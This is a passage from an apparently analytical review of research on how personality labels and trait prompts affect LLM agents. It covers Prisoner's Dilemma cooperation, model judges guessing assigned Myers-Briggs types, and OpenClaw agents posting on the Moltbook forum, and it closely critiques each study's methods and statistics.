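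But Qiu's further runs show that T and F types still differ without the instruction. In one run, the prompt gave only the type and its popular nickname, as in "ESTP (Entrepreneur)". The split between T and F became slightly sharper, and many pairs of NF types cooperated in every round. The nicknames carry some meaning, since a "Mediator" sounds more cooperative than a "Commander", but they contain far less information than the full descriptions. The ESFP was the least cooperative F type both with its full description, which mentions neither harmony nor the welfare of others, and without it. The description's wording therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The model evidently has its own associations with the four letters, and these are consistent with Qiu's descriptions.

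The other player's label also affects whether agents cooperate. In the main experiment, agents could see their partner's type. If the two players' moves are treated as independent, the points scored correspond to partners cooperating in roughly 40 percent of rounds against T types and 56 percent against F types. Qiu then removed the agents' own labels but left their partners' visible, and the unlabelled agents still cooperated more with F types. Agent 34's refusal at the club fair could likewise have depended partly on agent 24 being an ENFJ.

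Before the games, Qiu tested whether agents would answer in line with their assigned types, using four questions, one per axis, and no worked examples. Agents picked the answer that fitted their type 95.6 percent of the time on T/F, 90.6 percent on E/I, 88.1 percent on J/P and 80.6 percent on S/N. The J/P label had no effect on cooperation in the games, even though agents usually answered its question in line with their type.

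### Fifty agents in a network

Qiu next placed 50 agents in networks, where each one played only its neighbours and could see what share of them had cooperated in the previous round. In a regular grid-like network, 47.8 percent of pairings ended in mutual cooperation. When half of the links were rewired at random, this fell to 36.7 percent. Qiu calls this a paradox of connectivity, because the shortcuts that help information travel also seem to break up clusters of cooperators. The regular network had more mutual cooperation with all three random seeds, but the choice of seed made a bigger difference than the choice of network. The regular network reached 64.6 percent with one seed and 47.8 percent with another.

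The sentence about the neighbours had a larger effect than the shape of the network, roughly doubling mutual cooperation in the regular network. Without it, mutual cooperation was about 24 percent in every network. Qiu describes this as a collapse, but it is the level we should expect from the two-player results. If each player independently cooperates 49 percent of the time, both cooperate in 0.49² = 24 percent of rounds. An agent's surroundings can therefore strongly affect cooperation even when its own record of past rounds doesn't.

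In a different kind of network, a few agents called hubs have far more links than the rest. With types assigned at random, 43.8 percent of pairings cooperated. Making the five best-connected agents ESFJs raised this to 67.5 percent, and making them ENTJs lowered it to 28.0 percent. Some of the gap arises simply because hubs play more games than other agents. The effect also varied by seed, and with one seed the ESFJ hubs added only about 6 percentage points. ESFJ and ENTJ differ on both S/N and T/F, but S/N made almost no difference in the two-player games, so T/F is the more likely cause.

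### Agreeableness as the active ingredient

If an F label works by making an agent considerate of others, directly instructing the agent to be agreeable should have a similar effect, since agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to the F pole. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (*Scientific Reports*, June 2026).

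Their agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed computer strategies instead of against each other. One always cooperated, one always defected and one moved at random. The other two were tit-for-tat and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then always defects. Each condition had 100 games of ten rounds. Using fixed opponents is an improvement because the agent's behaviour can't change the opponent's strategy, which would in turn affect how the agent plays.

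Sakai and colleagues gave each of three models a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. All three scored about 4.3 out of 5 on agreeableness, above the human average of 3.7. The models then played once without any personality and once with their own scores in the prompt, which raised cooperation. Without a personality, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected, which earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. With its scores in the prompt, it cooperated almost every time against opponents that reciprocated.

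In the last experiment, Sakai and colleagues set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. Agreeableness had the largest effect in every model. At its lowest setting, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the opponent that always cooperated. This scored poorly against tit-for-tat, where permanent defection earns only 14 points. At the highest setting, GPT-4o cooperated more even with the opponent that always defected, so it earned less in that game. GPT-5 was harder to exploit. The other four traits had little effect, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo.

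However, the comparison between traits favours agreeableness. The program translated each score into a sentence. An agreeableness score of 1 became a statement that the agent is highly competitive and strongly puts its own interests first, and a 5 that it is highly cooperative and trusting. The sentences for extraversion concern solitude and company, and those for conscientiousness concern planning. Only the agreeableness sentence mentions the choice that the game requires. The experiment shows that these models follow such an instruction, and that GPT-4o and GPT-5 follow it exactly. It can't show whether agreeableness would still matter more than extraversion if both descriptions were equally relevant to the game.

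Besta and colleagues' games lack a baseline without personality labels, but Sakai and colleagues' unlabelled runs suggest what it might be. Without a personality, GPT-4o cooperated readily with opponents that reciprocated, whereas Qiu's unlabelled Llama agents almost always defected. If GPT-4o was as willing to cooperate in Besta and colleagues' games as in Sakai and colleagues', the T label pushed it towards defection, the opposite of what happened in Llama. This is a guess, because Besta and colleagues' instructions were more competitive. Still, the same gap between T and F types can come from labels having different effects in different models.

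### The same trait in three kinds of work

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can be disagreeable only by defecting, which directly affects the outcome. In most joint work, an agent can be rude and still do its part. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave the same low-agreeableness prompt to agents in teams of three writing software, teams of five developing research ideas, and pairs haggling over the price of a product. The prompt called the agents very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish and so on. A model judge counted the milestones that the coding and research teams reached.

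| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% in every condition |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |

Each cell gives the figure without a personality prompt and then with low agreeableness. (For Claude's bargaining, Keluskar and colleagues give the starting rate as 31 percent in one place and 40 percent in another.)

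The agents' tone changed in every setting. Claude's coding agents called each other incompetent fools but finished as much of the work as before. Keluskar and colleagues attribute this to what the agents were producing. They argue that code has to follow the rules of a programming language however badly the programmers get on, whereas a research idea comes entirely from the discussion and a bargain needs someone to accept it.

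The explanation is plausible, but the coding result is weaker than it looks. Only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek also completed less. Their confidence intervals run from a slight improvement to a loss of more than one standard deviation, so the results don't rule out a large effect. Grok-3 lost similar shares of its milestones in coding (24 percent) and research (30 percent), and Claude lost none in either, so the difference between coding and research is clear mainly in GPT-4o. The bargaining result, however, was the same in all three models that ever reached a deal.

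Keluskar and colleagues tested whether the disagreeable personality simply worked as an instruction not to agree. They told other agents to keep making offers but never accept one. GPT-4o agents given this instruction moved off their opening price in 63 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for the disagreeable agents and 95 percent for agents with no personality. The disagreeable agents therefore negotiated almost normally, although they then refused to close a deal.

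A second control replaced the insults with milder wording that described the agent as direct, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. GPT-4o's agreement rate was then 16 percent, compared with 1 percent under the harsh wording and its usual 37 percent. Its research milestones recovered most of the way, to 8.9, while those of Grok-3 and DeepSeek stayed low. The milder wording is close to the usual portrait of a T type, so it is probably a better guide than "very unkind" to how a T label would affect a negotiation.

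Even within one game, a trait can affect one decision but not another. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, studied the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split €40 and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. They gave 17 open-weight models profiles at five levels of selfishness. The share of proposers who chose an even split fell from 91 percent at the lowest level to 17 percent at the highest. About 80 percent of responders accepted an offer of €8 whatever their profile, although the profile changed the justifications they gave.

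Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters less when the incentives are explicit, as when a responder must choose between €8 and nothing. The profile may also give a responder no clear direction, since a greedy agent has a reason to take the money and a gentle one has a reason not to punish the proposer. But for a proposer, selfishness favours only one of the two options.

### Which axes have effects that repeat

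| Axis | Besta and colleagues, GPT-4o | Qiu, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| T / F | defection about 90% / 50% | cooperation 21.7% / 76.4% |
| E / I | honesty about 33% / 54% | cooperation 46.2% / 51.8% |
| J / P | J somewhat more honest | cooperation 49.0% / 49.0% |
| S / N | no systematic difference in honesty | cooperation 49.6% / 48.5% |

The evidence is strongest for the T/F axis. F types cooperated more than T types in GPT-4o, in Llama, and in two other small models that Qiu tried, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 3, F types cooperated 57.8 percent of the time and T types 2.1 percent. The gap in Qwen 2.5 was smaller but still statistically significant. The size of the label's effect therefore depends heavily on the model, but its direction has been the same each time. It also held when Qiu hid the partner's type and replaced the descriptions with official Myers-Briggs texts.

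Qiu found that F types also cooperated more than T types in Snowdrift, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, and in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff but a lone cooperator gets nothing. Which type scored higher depended on the game. T types did in the Prisoner's Dilemma (45.5 points against 41.2 over 20 rounds) and F types did in the Stag Hunt, while Snowdrift showed no significant difference. Besta and colleagues' advice to use T agents wherever individual payoff is critical therefore holds only for some games, and only with partners who let themselves be exploited.

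The evidence for an E/I effect on honesty comes from one model and an unknown number of games. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), which altered the model's internal activity instead of its prompt, found that higher agreeableness and higher conscientiousness both made agents lie less. Conscientiousness goes with the J pole, so this lends some support to the small J/P difference. The agreeableness result would also lead us to expect F types to be more honest than T types, but Besta and colleagues found no consistent difference. On cooperation, E/I made a difference of under 6 points in Llama, and Sakai and colleagues saw an effect of extraversion only in the oldest model they tested. A game of two moves gives an agent few chances to act introverted, since it can't leave early, stay quiet or choose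 its company.

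## Whether the assigned type can be recognised from the conversation

A conversation gives an agent more ways to show its personality than a choice between two moves. If an assigned type changes how an agent talks, a reader who sees only the transcript should be able to guess the type. Tim Krabbe and Xiaodan Shi tested this in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, using language models as the readers. They also tested whether training a model further on text labelled by type makes the types easier to recognise.

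### The dialogues and the judges

Krabbe and Shi used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. Each model wrote 225 two-person dialogues, 15 for each of five pairs of types in each of three scenarios. In the first scenario, two colleagues discuss which of them should lead the next team meeting. In the second, two first responders plan how to distribute medical goods after a disaster. In the third, two neighbours meet in a supermarket during a mask mandate, and the one wearing a mask confronts the one who isn't.

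Each turn was a separate model call, which received the current speaker's type, the conversation so far, the scenario and a few rules. But at the club fair, a single call wrote both parts.

Three larger models, Mistral Small 3.1 and two versions of Qwen3, then acted as judges. Each judge marked revealing passages, gave a short reason for each, and proposed a four-letter type for each speaker. Krabbe and Shi compared the judges' consensus with the assigned type and took a match as a sign that the model had played its part well. They caution that this is an indirect measure, since a wrong guess may be the judges' fault.

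### Forum posts as training data

Krabbe and Shi also made two further-trained variants of each model. Most of the training text came from 8,675 people who had posted in online forums and reported their own types. Because forum posts aren't dialogues, Krabbe and Shi added a collection of everyday conversations, which made up about 13 percent of the 582,000 examples. These conversations had no type labels, so a classifier trained on the forum posts labelled them.

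The forum labels are poor. In *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) asked trained annotators to re-label a sample of the same forum data, and estimated that 29 percent of the labels were incorrect. They put label leakage, where the writer gives the type away by discussing it, at 31 percent. A model trained on such posts may learn to identify INFJs by their mentions of being INFJs, which is little help in conversations where nobody discusses their type. The classifier would have carried these faults over to the everyday conversations.

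The types are also unevenly represented. Li and colleagues counted 6,676 introverts and 1,999 extraverts in the data. Intuitive types outnumbered sensing types by about seven to one. Krabbe and Shi reduced this second ratio to 3.7 to one by translating posts into German and back to create paraphrases, but they did not do the same for extraverts.

Forum style also affected the dialogues. One speaker tells another to stop making excuses, then signs off with "Love you lots!"

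### Which letters the judges got right

Accuracy is the share of speakers whose letter the judges named correctly. It can flatter a judge that always gives the same answer. With 50 introverts and 50 extraverts, a judge that calls everyone an extravert scores 50 percent. Krabbe and Shi therefore also report macro F1, which calculates

2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

for each letter and averages the two results. Here, "correct" is the number of times the judge used that letter correctly, and "errors" counts both the speakers with that letter whom it missed and those it wrongly gave the letter to. The judge in the example scores 0.67 for E and 0 for I, so its macro F1 is only 0.33.

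| Axis | Accuracy, Ministral / Qwen before further training | Accuracy, four further-trained variants | Judge agreement (alpha), Ministral / Qwen before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/F | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| J/P | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.58 |
| S/N | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.16 / 0.02 |
| E/I | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.43 |

Krabbe and Shi's further training lowered accuracy on every axis in both models, and the drop was statistically significant in every case except T/F in one Qwen variant. This is stronger evidence against their training set than against training in general, which may well help with better data. *Big5-Chat* (2024), which used Facebook posts scored on the Big Five to help build its training dialogues, found that training produced more pronounced traits than prompting did.

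We need to compare the accuracies with what guessing would score. Tossing a coin would score 50 percent on average, and always naming the more common letter would score at least 50 percent. Krabbe and Shi don't list the five pairs of types, so we can't tell how far above 50 percent the second method would score, if at all.

The F1 scores limit how uneven the split between letters could have been. For Ministral on T/F, accuracy and macro F1 were both 0.820. The two figures match only if about half of the correct answers were Ts and half were Fs, which means correctly identified Ts and Fs each made up roughly 41 percent of all speakers. Neither letter can then have had much less than 40 percent of the speakers, so always naming the more common one would score about 60 percent at most. The judges clearly beat that on T/F. On E/I and S/N, the same reasoning allows a split as uneven as seven to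 three, so always naming the more common letter could score up to 70 percent. The judges scored 53 to 62 percent on those axes, which may be no better than always naming the more common letter.

Qwen's 53 percent on E/I is also within sampling error of the 50 percent expected from guessing. With up to 450 speakers per model, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, and the actual uncertainty is larger because the speakers talked in pairs and shared only a few types.

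E/I was the hardest axis to recognise, yet it is central to the explanation that agent 34 refused at the club fair because it was reserved. T/F, the easiest to recognise, also had the clearest effect in the two-player games. The comparison with the club fair is loose because the models may differ, and because a label could make an agent decline more often without changing how it words a refusal. Even so, the judges identified E/I only slightly more often than chance, which is a reason to doubt that a polite refusal shows introversion.

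### Judges who agree on the wrong answer

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For example, if half the labels are E and half are I, two labels drawn at random differ half the time. Judges who disagree on a quarter of the speakers then score 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The usual advice is to rely on values of 0.8 or more and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. None of Krabbe and Shi's alphas for whole speakers reached 0.8.

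Agreement was lowest on S/N, at 0.02 to 0.16 across all six model variants. Labelled agents' own test answers were also least clear on this axis in the studies by Qiu and by Besta and colleagues. In one dialogue, a speaker remarks that six months ago they would not have believed everyone would have to wear masks. Both Qwen judges classified this as a hypothetical scenario and chose intuition, while the Mistral judge classified it as a practical concern with the present and chose sensing. When all the judges marked the same passage, their agreement on S/N was much higher (0.69), but there were only ten such passages.

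People find S/N hard to read too, though perhaps not to the same degree. *Top-Down Influence?* (2022), a study of chief executives' speech, lists it among the axes hardest to predict from text. Li and colleagues' trained annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 on S/N, almost the same as on E/I (0.48) and J/P (0.46), and somewhat below T/F (0.55). They labelled people's posts rather than agents' dialogues, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that S/N can be easier to recognise than it was for the model judges.

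On E/I, the judges agreed fairly well but were often wrong. If the letters are evenly split and each judge is independently right with probability p, alpha is (2p − 1)². An alpha of 0.43 would then mean that each judge is right about 83 percent of the time, and a majority of the three about 92 percent. For Qwen before further training, the judges' consensus was right only 53 percent of the time, so their agreement must have come mostly from something other than the assigned letter. In the smaller of the further-trained Qwen variants, alpha rose to 0.56 while accuracy fell to 46 percent.

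The scenario may have influenced the judges' answers. All three judges read "Hey! Put that thing back up!" as a sign of extraversion because it was direct and action-oriented. But the scenario calls for a confrontation, so an introvert in that role would have to be direct too. Krabbe and Shi don't report swapping the two types between roles. If more introverts than extraverts played the angrier neighbour, judges who equate directness with extraversion could score below 50 percent, as they did for all four further-trained variants. Running each pair of types in both roles would test this.

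### Larger models, better judges, other scenarios

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may be too small to play an introvert convincingly. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned Big Five personalities and other personas to five open-weight models and measured how consistently each persona came across. Their measure, entropy, is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. For assigned personalities, it was 0.38 in Ministral-8B, compared with 0.25 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.27 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Size therefore seems to help, and current frontier models may do better still.

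Reusens and colleagues also used a stronger judge, GPT-4o. Its chance-corrected agreement with human labels on 100 examples was 0.68, though that figure covers happiness, occupation and politics as well as personality. Even with this judge, the personas came across less consistently in chat than in survey answers, essays or social media posts. In chat, characteristics the researchers had assigned were not significantly more consistent than those they had left open.

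The underlying model's default way of speaking may be part of that difficulty. When Reusens and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only an occupation, every occupation except the economist came across as extraverted. Other models may have a similar tendency, which an introvert label would have to counteract. Krabbe and Shi did not test speakers without a personality label, so we can't tell how their judges would have classified either model's speech without one.

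Judges can be consistent without being accurate, even when the speakers are people. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models estimate people's Big Five scores from interviews about recent experiences. GPT-4o mini gave almost the same extraversion ratings each time it read the same interviews (repeatability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). But no model's estimates of any trait correlated above 0.25 with people's own questionnaire scores, and Llama's correlation for extraversion was −0.10. Older systems built to detect Myers-Briggs types did little better. Štajner and Yenikent (2021), in *Why Is MBTI Personality Detection from Texts a Difficult Task?*, report that the best of them rarely beat always guessing the most common class. These results are a reason to check a judge's accuracy, but they don't measure how well it would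 do on agents, since an agent instructed to play an introvert should be easier to recognise than a real introvert.

Like the two-player games, the three scenarios may have given introversion little room to show, since each speaker had to take its turn. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* used the same trait prompts in four settings and had a model judge rate each agent from 1 to 5 on every trait. The gaps between high and low traits were larger in ice-breaking and in a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire than in a refund dispute or when the agent was comforting someone. This explains the mask dispute better than the other two scenarios, which are joint decisions like the artwork task. In Krabbe and Shi's experiment, recognition averaged over the four axes showed no consistent trend from the least urgent scenario to the most urgent.

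The wording of the personality prompt may matter more. The low-extraversion prompt in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* listed "reserved, quiet, solitary, passive, withdrawn, subdued", which comes close to telling the agent how to talk. Krabbe and Shi describe giving the speaker's type, which is closer to a bare label.

### How word counts can differ when judges can't tell

Introverted and extraverted agents can use measurably different language. For *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues ran ten conversations per personality with GPT-4o mini agents in each of two settings, an ice-breaker and a dispute over a refund. The extravert's replies averaged 91 words in the ice-breaker and 56 in the dispute, compared with 56 and 41 for the introvert. A word-counting program also found differences in 11 categories of words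 in the ice-breaker and 15 in the dispute. In the dispute, the extravert used "you" more than three times as often, while the introvert used about twice as many words related to insight.

A classifier trained to detect extraversion labelled 68 percent of the extravert's replies in the dispute as extraverted, and the same share of the introvert's. In ice-breaking, it labelled 97.5 percent of the extravert's replies as extraverted and 50 percent of the introvert's.

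These results are compatible because two agents' averages can differ detectably even when single replies are hard to classify. Han and colleagues listed only word categories with a Cohen's d above 0.5, meaning that the gap between the two averages was more than half the typical spread within each group. If replies from two agents follow bell curves of equal width with a d of 0.5, the best cut-off classifies only 60 percent of single replies correctly. Yet with 50 independent replies from each agent, the gap between the averages would be 2.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

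Reading more replies makes the type easier to recognise. Averaging over four independent replies doubles d to 1 and raises the best possible accuracy to 69 percent, and averaging over sixteen raises it to 84 percent. But the judge still has to choose the right feature and a cut-off that suits the setting. The introvert averaged 56.30 words per reply in ice-breaking and the extravert 56.32 in the refund dispute, so a judge that relied on length alone could not tell them apart without knowing what was normal for each setting.

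The same problem appears in Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025), *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*. They created an introverted and an extraverted expert on Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach" and asked them 94 questions. The extravert's answers were longer on average and used emojis, but Google's Gemini, which judged the answers, labelled most of both agents' answers introverted. The most common reason it gave was that the explanation was detailed, as one would expect from any poetry expert. In a preliminary assessment, human language experts could see the intended personality in most of the conversations.

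Thirty people who watched Han and colleagues' two agents as animated characters also told them apart, rating the extravert as clearly more extraverted. The characters had different gestures, facial expressions and voices, so the viewers weren't judging words alone, although most said the verbal cues had influenced them more. The viewers also had an advantage over Krabbe and Shi's judges because each of them saw both agents in the same setting and could compare them. Model judges could have the same advantage if they read two versions of a scene that differed only in whether one speaker was assigned E or I, and had to say which version had the introvert.

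## Personality file, underlying model and working rules compared on a live social network

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Much like Reddit users, agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, but people can only watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer, and owners typically give their agents simple personality traits, according to Fortune (2026).

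Researchers who study the forum from outside have found little trace of these personalities. *Form Without Function* (2026) compared agents' public bios with their posts and found that they shared only 2.3 percent of their vocabulary. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and that the match weakened as they interacted more. But an agent's bio may differ from its instructions, and outsiders usually can't see which model it runs on. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to one another, and could only attribute this to their "underlying model or initial prompt". Researchers have to run their own agents to separate the effects of the model from those of the prompt.

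### Thirteen agents for a week

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on the social network Moltbook for one week. An OpenClaw agent reads its instructions from several text files, including one that describes its personality and another that sets its working rules, including how to use its memory.

The control agent had OpenClaw's default versions of both files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it in their personality file, and four others differed in their underlying model. The last four had extra working rules, which gave them high or low autonomy and either allowed or forbade memory of earlier sessions.

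A timer started a session for each agent every 20 minutes, for a total of about 400 sessions per agent. In each session, the agent had to reply to comments on its posts, read the 25 newest posts on the forum, comment on three that interested it, and write a new post if it had something to say.

Wilson and colleagues measured the average length of an agent's posts and comments, and the number of communities it took part in. They also counted question marks and phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", and divided each count by the number of sentences.

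| Agent | What differed from the control | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 91.9 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | personality file | 9.3 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5 |
| Explainer | personality file | 261.5 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | personality file | 122.1 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | personality file | 84.3 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | model | 215.9 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
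| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | model | 190.9 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | model | 95.6 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | model | 144.5 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |
| Maverick | rules: high autonomy, memory | 89.0 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 8 |
| Drifter | rules: high autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Sentinel | rules: low autonomy, memory | 84.5 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4 |
| Ghost | rules: low autonomy, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11 |

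### Is personality the dominant lever?

The study's abstract calls personality "the dominant behavioral lever" and cites the spread in length. Average length varied 28-fold across the personality files, from 9.3 to 261.5 words, and 2.3-fold across the five models (including the control's), from 92 to 216 words.

Most of the 28-fold range comes from Oracle, whose personality file tells it to speak rarely and says that one precise sentence is better than a paragraph. Without Oracle, the range is 84 to 261 words, or 3.1-fold, which is not much wider than the range across models.

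Explainer's length also follows from its instructions, which call for a complete answer to every question and for headers or numbered steps in long responses. The files for Mirror, the control and Contrarian set no length beyond the default file's advice to be concise when needed and thorough when it matters. These three averaged between 84 and 122 words, a less than 1.5-fold difference that is smaller than the one across models.

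This last comparison sets three personality files against five models, and ranges tend to widen as more agents are included. The typical gap between two agents avoids that problem. In a pair of models, the one that wrote more produced 1.6 times as much as the other on average (the geometric mean over all pairs), compared with 1.3 times for pairs of the three remaining personality files.

Dropping the highest and lowest values would shrink any range, but Oracle and Explainer are worth setting aside because Wilson and colleagues wrote the outcome into the instructions. They chose the four personalities partly to contrast verbose agents with withholding ones, and then measured verbosity. They acknowledge this in their closing comparison, where they explain that personality files produced the widest spread because the files directly encode the desired style of output. They conclude that no layer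 "dominates universally", which fits the data better than the abstract does.

The personality file is still a good place to ask an agent to be terse, but we can't tell from the study whether a reserved temperament would have made the agent terse without that request.

### Trait descriptions and direct orders

A trait description, such as "calm" or "warm", leaves the model to work out what such an agent would do, whereas a direct behavioural order specifies the action. The four personality files contain both, as this paraphrase shows.

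| Agent | Approximate type | Trait descriptions | Direct orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | INTJ | calm, cryptic, slightly eerie, never warm | prefer one sentence to a paragraph; never ask questions; post or comment once per long session |
| Explainer | ENFJ | warm, enthusiastic, a little nerdy | answer completely; use plenty of examples and bullet points; follow up on conversations |
| Contrarian | ENTJ | sharp, dry, intellectually confident | play devil's advocate even when you agree; explain every disagreement; look for threads with a strong consensus |
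| Mirror | ISFJ | warm, flexible, present | match the other agent's tone and reuse its words; almost always reply; post a lot |

The clearest results in the personality group all match an instruction the agent was given. Oracle wrote about one sentence at a time and never asked a question. Contrarian used phrases of disagreement three times as often as the control. Anyone could have predicted these results from the instructions without knowing what an INTJ or an ENTJ is. The agreeableness prompts in Sakai and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma study had the same problem.

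Some of the agents' instructions went untested. Wilson and colleagues' tables omit how many posts and comments each agent made, so we know that Oracle's comments were short but not how often it posted or commented. The session routine also required comments every time, which conflicted with Oracle's instruction to post or comment once per long session. This gap is unfortunate because how often an agent speaks up is arguably a better measure of introversion than how long its comments are.

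*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tested the difference between descriptions and orders more directly. Its agents played three investigation games with the same actions but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder. Over 1,890 sessions with three models and ten personas, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona did. A persona had a similar effect in all three games only when its description contained words that directly matched the available actions. Removing those words from one such persona reduced its consistency across the games by 95 percent.

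However, a working rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Ghost and Sentinel were instructed to prefer short, measured responses, but they averaged 93 and 85 words, about the same as the control. Maverick and Drifter, which had no such instruction, averaged 89 and 66. Only Oracle became terse, possibly because brevity runs through its whole personality file, whereas the instruction to Ghost and Sentinel was one of 14 rules added to the end of a long file. The model may also have treated 90 words as short already.

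### The Myers-Briggs types

None of the agents had a Myers-Briggs type in its instructions. Wilson and colleagues attached the types as approximations to help readers grasp the four characters, so the experiment didn't test type labels.

Even as approximations, the types are unreliable. Wilson and colleagues class Mirror as an ISFJ, an introverted type, but their Big Five table gives it high extraversion. Its personality file supports the table, since it calls for a highly interactive agent that posts often and replies to almost everyone. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Oracle and Mirror took part in fewer communities partly because of their introverted personalities, but if Mirror is an extravert, only Oracle fits that explanation.

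### What the control agent can and can't show

The control agent also has a personality, which comes from OpenClaw's default personality file. The file encourages the agent to have opinions, to disagree, and to find things amusing or boring. It includes the line that an assistant without a personality is "just a search engine with extra steps". The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing one personality with another.

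The groups also received different instructions at the start of each session. The control and the four personality agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality" (the personality file), the agents on other models to engage "with the platform", and the last four to engage according to their working rules. This affects comparisons between the control and the last eight agents, but not comparisons within a group.

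For example, all four agents on other models asked fewer questions and disagreed more than the Gemini control. Gemini may tend to ask more questions and disagree less than the other models, or the control's different session instruction may have contributed. But length ranged from 96 to 216 words among the four agents, which all had the same instruction, so the instruction can't explain those differences.

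The session instruction could also explain why all four agents with new working rules disagreed less than the control, at 5 to 7 percent compared with 11 percent. It no longer pointed them to the personality file, which encourages agents to have opinions. The rates were lower even though Maverick and Drifter had rules to express opinions, while Ghost and Sentinel had rules to avoid strong ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the default rules make agents more assertive than the modified versions do. But the session instruction seems at least as likely an explanation, because the modified versions contain the whole default text, with new rules added at the end.

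The paper's account of topic breadth is inconsistent. Its section on models calls breadth the "starkest divergence", since Claude Sonnet and GPT stayed in one community while Qwen visited six and the control eight. The later comparison says that the choice of model had surprisingly little effect on breadth. It reasons that the control's breadth must come from its default instructions because none of the other models matched its eight communities. But the agents on other models had the same default files, so if those files were enough to produce a broad range of topics, Sonnet and GPT should have had one too. The table suggests that the model, or possibly the session instruction, caused the difference from the control.

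### One agent per condition

Wilson and colleagues ran only one agent in each condition, so we can't tell how much two agents with the same set-up would differ. Each agent's 400 sessions make its average fairly precise, but the sessions aren't independent, because OpenClaw carries an agent's history from one session to the next.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much identical agents would differ. The control and the four agents with new working rules all ran on Gemini with the default personality file. Their posts averaged from 66 to 93 words, a 1.4-fold range, and they visited between 4 and 11 communities. Some of that spread may come from the rules, so the estimate is probably too high. Still, the range in length is about as wide as the one across Mirror, the control and Contrarian. The personality agents visited 4 to 9 communities, within the range above, so the study gives no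 good evidence that personality affected how many communities an agent visited. Oracle's brevity, Explainer's long answers and Contrarian's disagreements are well outside the corresponding ranges, as are the lengths of the posts by Qwen and the two Claude models.

The memory results are especially vulnerable to chance. Ghost and Sentinel had the same cautious rules, but Ghost, which had no memory, visited 11 communities, while Sentinel, which had memory, visited 4. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it doesn't form habits. Among the high-autonomy agents, however, the one without memory visited 5 communities, while Maverick, which had memory, visited 8. Lack of memory might have opposite effects at different levels of autonomy, but four agents are too few to distinguish that from chance. The two agents described as having no memory may also have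 had some, if OpenClaw's running session history still contained their earlier visits.

### Crossing personalities with models

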